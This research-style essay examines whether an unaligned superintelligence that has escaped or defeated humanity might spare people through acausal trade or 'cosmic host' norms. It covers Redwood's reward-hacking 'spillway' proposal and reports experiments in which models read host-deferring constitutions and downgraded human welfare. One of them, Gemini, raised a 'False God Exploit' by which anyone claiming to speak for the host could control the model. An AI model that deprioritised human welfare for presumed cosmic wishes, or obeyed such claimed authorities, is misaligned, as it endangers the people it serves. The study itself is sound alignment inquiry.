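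The proposal most similar to utility diversification is probably the "spillway motivation" in Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. Developers would give a model a second, harmless desire for a high score on its current task. If faulty training then rewarded cheating, it would strengthen this desire rather than something more dangerous. *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* reports early results in which this reduced cheating after training, even though training had reinforced cheating. This is some evidence that developers can add a second motive on purpose. But they can give out scores themselves, so this motive is much easier to train and satisfy than a desire for distant cookies.

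These proposals are meant for AIs that humans can still restrain. The proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs* works only if the AI is more confident of being paid than of winning a rebellion, and Redwood Research doesn't expect that satisfying an AI's easy-to-satisfy preferences would restrain it if it were vastly more powerful than humanity. Bostrom's plan covers the case they leave out, in which the AI has already won and only distant superintelligences have anything to offer it.

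### Whether the buyers would be friendly

In his sum, Bostrom assumes that alien AIs are on the whole indifferent to humans, apart from the few friendly ones. But anyone who can guess the recipe can gain influence, and the formula doesn't favour friendly AIs. If others wanted something terrible to happen to people, they could gain influence just as easily. The filters are supposed to help, but humans have never observed an alien AI and can only guess which origins produce kind ones.

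Porous values at least give hostile minds little scope for extortion. U2 can't fall below zero, and there would be few cookies without a trade anyway, so an alien that refuses to make a cookie leaves our AI no worse off than if they had never traded. The danger is what the alien might ask for in return for making one.

Bostrom also suggests that giving other AIs some influence might be good in itself, and that other civilisations might be more likely to do the same if we did. He later argued in *AI creation and the cosmic host* that humility towards such minds may be more appropriate than insisting on our own convictions. This argument gives us a reason to share power with them, but it doesn't make them more likely to protect us.

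*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* discusses a similar gamble that involves radio contact instead of acausal trade. It argues that people should normally avoid listening to alien signals, which could come from a hostile AI. But if they were about to create a paperclip maximiser anyway, they would have little to lose by listening, and a message from aliens who had built a friendly AI might be their only hope. The same argument supports giving porous values to an AI that would otherwise kill everyone. It is much weaker for an AI that might have spared people without outside influence, because strangers could then use acausal trade to make it treat people worse.

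## Norms among advanced civilisations

An acausal trade to spare humans needs a particular buyer who wants them to survive. Powerful minds might also settle on general rules of conduct, which a new superintelligence would follow much as an immigrant obeys the laws of a new country. If those rules included leaving weaker civilisations alone, humans would not need a buyer.

### The cosmic host

In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, a 2024 draft, Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever would make such rules. He defines it as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate across the whole cosmos, including any multiverse. Its members could be civilisations that span galaxies, simulators, superintelligences or gods. His argument has six steps, and he is far more confident of some than of others.

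| Claim | How firmly Bostrom puts it |
|---|---|
| A cosmic host exists | It probably does |
| There are regions it does not directly control | There may be |
| It cares what happens in them | It may |
| It can influence them indirectly | It might |
| Its members share norms | They may |
| Humans, and any superintelligence they build, have reason to follow the norms | They would, if the norms exist |

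Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. Someone might be simulating us, for example, or the universe might be large enough to contain many advanced civilisations. Superintelligences that humans build later would also count as a host.

The host might care about distant places for their own sake or for strategic reasons. For example, one member might want humans to behave in a certain way because a second member models human behaviour and uses the result to decide how to treat something the first cares about. The host could influence a place it can't reach through acausal trade, by offering an AI there something the AI wants elsewhere.

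Norms could arise if the members came to want the same things, perhaps because societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves tend to develop in the same direction. They could also arise if members met or predicted one another's choices. But Bostrom allows that the members might ignore one another or fight.

Bostrom argues that if there are norms, a new superintelligence would have two kinds of reason to follow them. The prudential reason is that the cosmic host may be able to affect things the superintelligence cares about. The moral reason is like that of a train passenger whose companions in a sleeping compartment have all asked to keep the window open. He may owe it to them to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Bostrom notes that moral reasons may sway only an AI with moral motives, so a paperclip maximiser would probably respond only to the prudential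 ones.

### From norms to mercy

Bostrom doesn't say that the norms protect weak civilisations. The good "cosmic citizen" he describes respects the interests of the host, and humans are not yet members. To conclude that an unaligned AI would spare its makers, one needs four more claims:

1. The norms protect weak civilisations, including from the AIs they build.
2. The AI can work this out.
3. Members of the host can tell whether the AI complied.
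4. They reward compliance with something worth more to the AI than what it gives up.

These claims don't have to be likely, because the AI would lose so little by sparing people. Ord estimates that a year's delay would lose it 2 × 10^-10 of its universe-shard. If the host's reward were worth a millionth of the shard, the AI should comply as long as there was more than a 0.02% chance that all four claims were true.

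However, the norms might demand the opposite, such as that a new superintelligence secure every available resource for the host as fast as it can. As with simulators, the argument then requires norms that reward mercy to be more likely than equally generous norms that reward ruthlessness, here by at least 0.02 percentage points. This margin is tiny, but it is hard to be sure even which kind of norm is more likely.

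### Whether the norms would favour the weak

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, describes morality as growing out of norms shaped mostly by powerful individuals and coalitions, and asks whether this leaves the weak at their mercy. He suggests several ways norms that protect the weak could still arise. A faction trying to overthrow another might promise to protect the wider population in return for support. Altruists might use their influence on behalf of the weak. A group might also adopt a rule such as "Help anyone in need" for its own members' benefit, and later find that the rule covers many outsiders.

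The first of these applies poorly to humans, who could add almost nothing to either side in a struggle between superintelligences. The second is more promising, because protecting a planet takes so few resources that a handful of altruistic members might persuade the rest to tolerate such a rule, even if most didn't care.

Bostrom hopes that a modest amount of concern for the weak would be enough to help all lesser beings. He suggests that one good reason to rescue a bumble bee that strays into the house is "to play C with the great unknown", where C means cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. He guesses that the norms favour cooperation, modesty and not harming things the host is likely to care about, and that humans should secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms. These hopes and guesses do not establish that the host cares about creatures like us.

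Much would depend on who had a say in the norms. Bostrom lists possible voting rules, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of available energy, and warns humans against insisting on whichever they find fairest. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun produces about 4 × 10^26. If votes went by energy use, a civilisation that captured the full output of a star like the Sun would have about 20 trillion times as many votes as present-day humanity.

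Advanced civilisations might also be hostile. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) doubts that all advanced species would respect other cultures, because everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) adds that even aliens with no bias against humans could harm them. For instance, aliens who wanted to maximise total happiness might conclude that they could produce more of it by using the Earth for something else.

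Many members of the host could be unaligned AIs that destroyed their makers. Bostrom considers the possibility that attempts to build a friendly AI tend to go wrong in the same way everywhere and produce AIs with the same goal. Members that arose this way might prefer humans to fail too, since their failure would produce another AI with the same goal.

If failures produced AIs with competing, resource-hungry goals, the host might prefer humans to succeed. Bostrom thinks the host could care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants, and that its cooperativeness may depend on whether its goals are resource-satiable. Human values seem to be resource-satiable. People would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of 100. If someone valued galaxies by the square root of their number, the certain galaxy would be worth 1 and the gamble only 0.1. A paperclip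 maximiser would be indifferent, because the expected number of galaxies is the same.

This gives the host a reason to hope that humans keep control of their AI. It gives an AI that has already escaped much less reason to spare humans, because by then they have lost the resources that would have made them good partners.

### What the host might want from humans

Bostrom also suggests that the host may want humans to build superintelligence. The host has little influence here at present, because humans mostly don't know its norms or care about them, and have little power beyond their own planet. A superintelligence could understand the norms better and do far more to carry them out. A superintelligence that completely shared the host's wishes would shut itself down if it concluded that the host wanted it gone. By the same logic, it would get rid of humans if it concluded that the host wanted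 that.

On this view, the host would object most to delays that made it much more likely that nobody ever built a superintelligence. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses, one by a developer a year ahead of its rivals that stops to check its safety measures, and one imposed by governments that ban work on advanced AI worldwide. The developer's pause is more likely to end by itself, because competitors will catch up, whereas support for the ban could harden. He thinks the host might still prefer humans to solve the alignment problem first, provided this didn't greatly raise the risk that they never build a superintelligence.

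A critic who examined Bostrom's argument in March 2026 wondered whether humans could ask for something in return. Without humans, this region might never have a superintelligence that followed the norms, and keeping them alive would use almost none of the superintelligence's resources. It might therefore protect its makers in exchange for having been created. The critic calls this half-baked because the AI would have to treat its own conduct as evidence of how similar AIs elsewhere treat their makers, and care how those makers are treated. Soares's objection to cooperate-rocks also applies if people would build the AI whether or not it was going to protect them.

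### Ordinary norms

Critch is more hopeful about what the norms contain. He argues that a civilisation should work out what many others value and produce that, so that all of them reward it at once, rather than look for distant trading partners one at a time. A civilisation could also help shape the norms, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade.

Critch thinks the most likely rules are about respecting boundaries, such as skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Such a rule would require aliens to get our consent before visiting the Earth, and distant civilisations to get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. Critch thinks boundaries are a natural subject for shared norms because they are so conspicuous that anyone who thinks about such a rule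 can easily imagine many others thinking about the same one.

A norm like this would protect people from their own AI as well as from visitors, because an AI that killed them or scanned their brains without permission would be crossing their boundaries.

One reader asked why civilisations would bother with norms when they could merge their goals into a single utility function. Critch replied that they would first have to agree on how to merge, and that this is a question about boundaries. Suppose two AIs that each want planets for themselves merge and have 100 planets to divide. Before the merger, one of them rewrote itself to value each planet 1,000 times as much. If the merged AI maximises the sum of their utilities, that AI gets all 100. If it maximises the product, each gets 50, because multiplying one side's utility by 1,000 doesn't change which division has the highest product.

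Another reader thought Critch was reading human morality into the cosmos. Most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we can't guess, and they would then have a norm against spirals that no human philosopher had thought of. The reader also doubted that a paperclip maximiser that followed the norms would be kind to humans. An agent with little to fear from others has less reason to be considerate, and the norms might cover only minds more advanced than ours. Humans might already have disqualified themselves by how they treat animals.

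Critch doesn't claim that the norms will save anyone. People constantly break norms they know about, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey cosmic ones. He agreed with a third reader who objected that norms describe a settled state of affairs, and that the years before superintelligence are nothing like one.

### Finding out what the norms are

Nobody has heard from the host, so people can only guess at its norms by thinking about morality or looking at the sky. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) takes the second approach. It assumes that very old societies or AIs probably exist, or once did, and that they have developed morally. Because they don't seem to have harnessed whole galaxies or settled every available planet, it concludes that humans should probably not aim to do so either.

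The conclusion is only as good as its assumptions, because the sky would look the same if no other civilisations existed or if they were all dormant. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) explores the idea that advanced civilisations are dormant until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient. Civilisations would not all have to choose this independently, since we might live in the territory of an old civilisation that enforces it. An enforcer that close could also protect weaker civilisations, and an AI would have to obey it whatever decision theory the AI followed. But we cannot infer from a quiet sky whether the enforcer would want to protect them.

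A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms, but it might still need evidence to settle questions that it couldn't answer by reasoning, such as whether any other civilisations exist. The host would have a similar problem in checking on the AI. The critic points out that messages between civilisations could take thousands of years, and that each civilisation might be able to verify only what happened where its territory met another's. An AI's treatment of its makers takes place on a single planet, possibly deep inside its territory, so its neighbours would have to find survivors or infer what the AI had done by modelling it.

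### Whether civilisations would expand and reason alike

A host can enforce norms only if some of its members care about what happens elsewhere. The critic lists reasons why advanced civilisations might not care. The novelist Stanisław Lem imagined societies that grow until they can't manage their own complexity and then withdraw into their surroundings. Energy shortages and the difficulty of coordinating across light years might stop others from expanding. Some might leave other civilisations alone on principle, or hide for fear of attack. Intelligence might also fade in a species so well adapted that nothing in its environment surprised it.

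The usual reply is that even if nearly everyone in a civilisation prefers to stay at home, a splinter group can launch probes once they are cheap enough. This is a good reason to expect that someone will expand, but a group that left home to gather resources seems unlikely to protect weaker civilisations.

The critic also doubts that alien minds would reason alike. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution doesn't tend towards human-like intelligence. Octopuses, for example, have dexterous limbs but haven't developed technology such as radio telescopes, perhaps because they have never needed it. Many animals do well with simple rules that suit their surroundings, and an alien species might thrive without anything resembling human decision theory. This objection matters most for norms that are supposed to arise without contact, since those depend on civilisations predicting one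 another or choosing alike.

Even so, the critic sketches five principles that cooperative civilisations might share:

- Keep one's beliefs accurate.
- Give some weight to every being whose welfare matters.
- Put the prevention of extreme suffering first.
- Cooperate with those whose choices are linked to one's own.
- Prefer actions that can be undone.

The second and fifth would give humans considerable protection, because nobody can undo an extinction. But the list is meant for agents that already cooperate and care about the whole universe. It gives no reason for an AI that does neither to adopt it.

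### How language models respond to the idea

The critic then tested whether language models could be persuaded to put the host's wishes first, and published the results as *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*. The test started from 37 rules modelled on an early version of Anthropic's constitution for its models. Six AI delegates proposed amendments. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, five represented schools of human ethics and the sixth the host. Another step combined their amendments into a constitution for a superintelligence that gave the host either a 10% or a 90% chance of existing. The 90% version put much less weight on human welfare.

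The models faced 30 dilemmas drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, with or without a constitution to read first. In each, they chose between an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first and one that followed the host's presumed wishes. Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's answer 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for two versions of Claude Opus and 0–11% for two versions of GPT-5. After reading the 90% constitution, Gemini chose it 35% of the time. The three Claude models reacted differently from one another:

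| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Host's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

To test whether Gemini was reacting only to the mention of aliens and simulations, the critic wrote a constitution that left these out but kept the reasoning about policies and commitments. Gemini's preference for the host's answer rose by 25 points, more than with the 90% constitution. This suggests that the decision theory influenced Gemini's preference, but the new constitution also dropped a rule that put preventing suffering first, which could explain part of the rise.

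That rule mattered in a dilemma called "Empathy Engine", where the host's answer meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models chose that answer without a constitution but rejected it after reading the 90% version. One version of Qwen3 argued that if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, they would destroy their basis for cooperation. This resembles the argument from shared reasoning, and it treats mercy as a condition of being a trustworthy partner.

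The models were less persuasive as advocates. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's paper, the one told to be more sympathetic to it had largely conceded by the 24th turn. In another discussion, Gemini 3 Pro was given the 10% constitution but insisted that the figure was 90%, even after the other models quoted the text. Gemini also pointed out that if an AI defers to the host, anyone who convinces it that they speak for the host might be able to control it, a danger Gemini called the "False God Exploit".

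Most of the results come from only three runs per model, and language models wrote the dilemmas. Reading a constitution influences a model much less than training on one does, and developers have since released more capable models. The dilemmas also deliberately set the host's wishes against human welfare, so the results don't show whether a model that believed in cosmic norms would expect those norms to protect humans.
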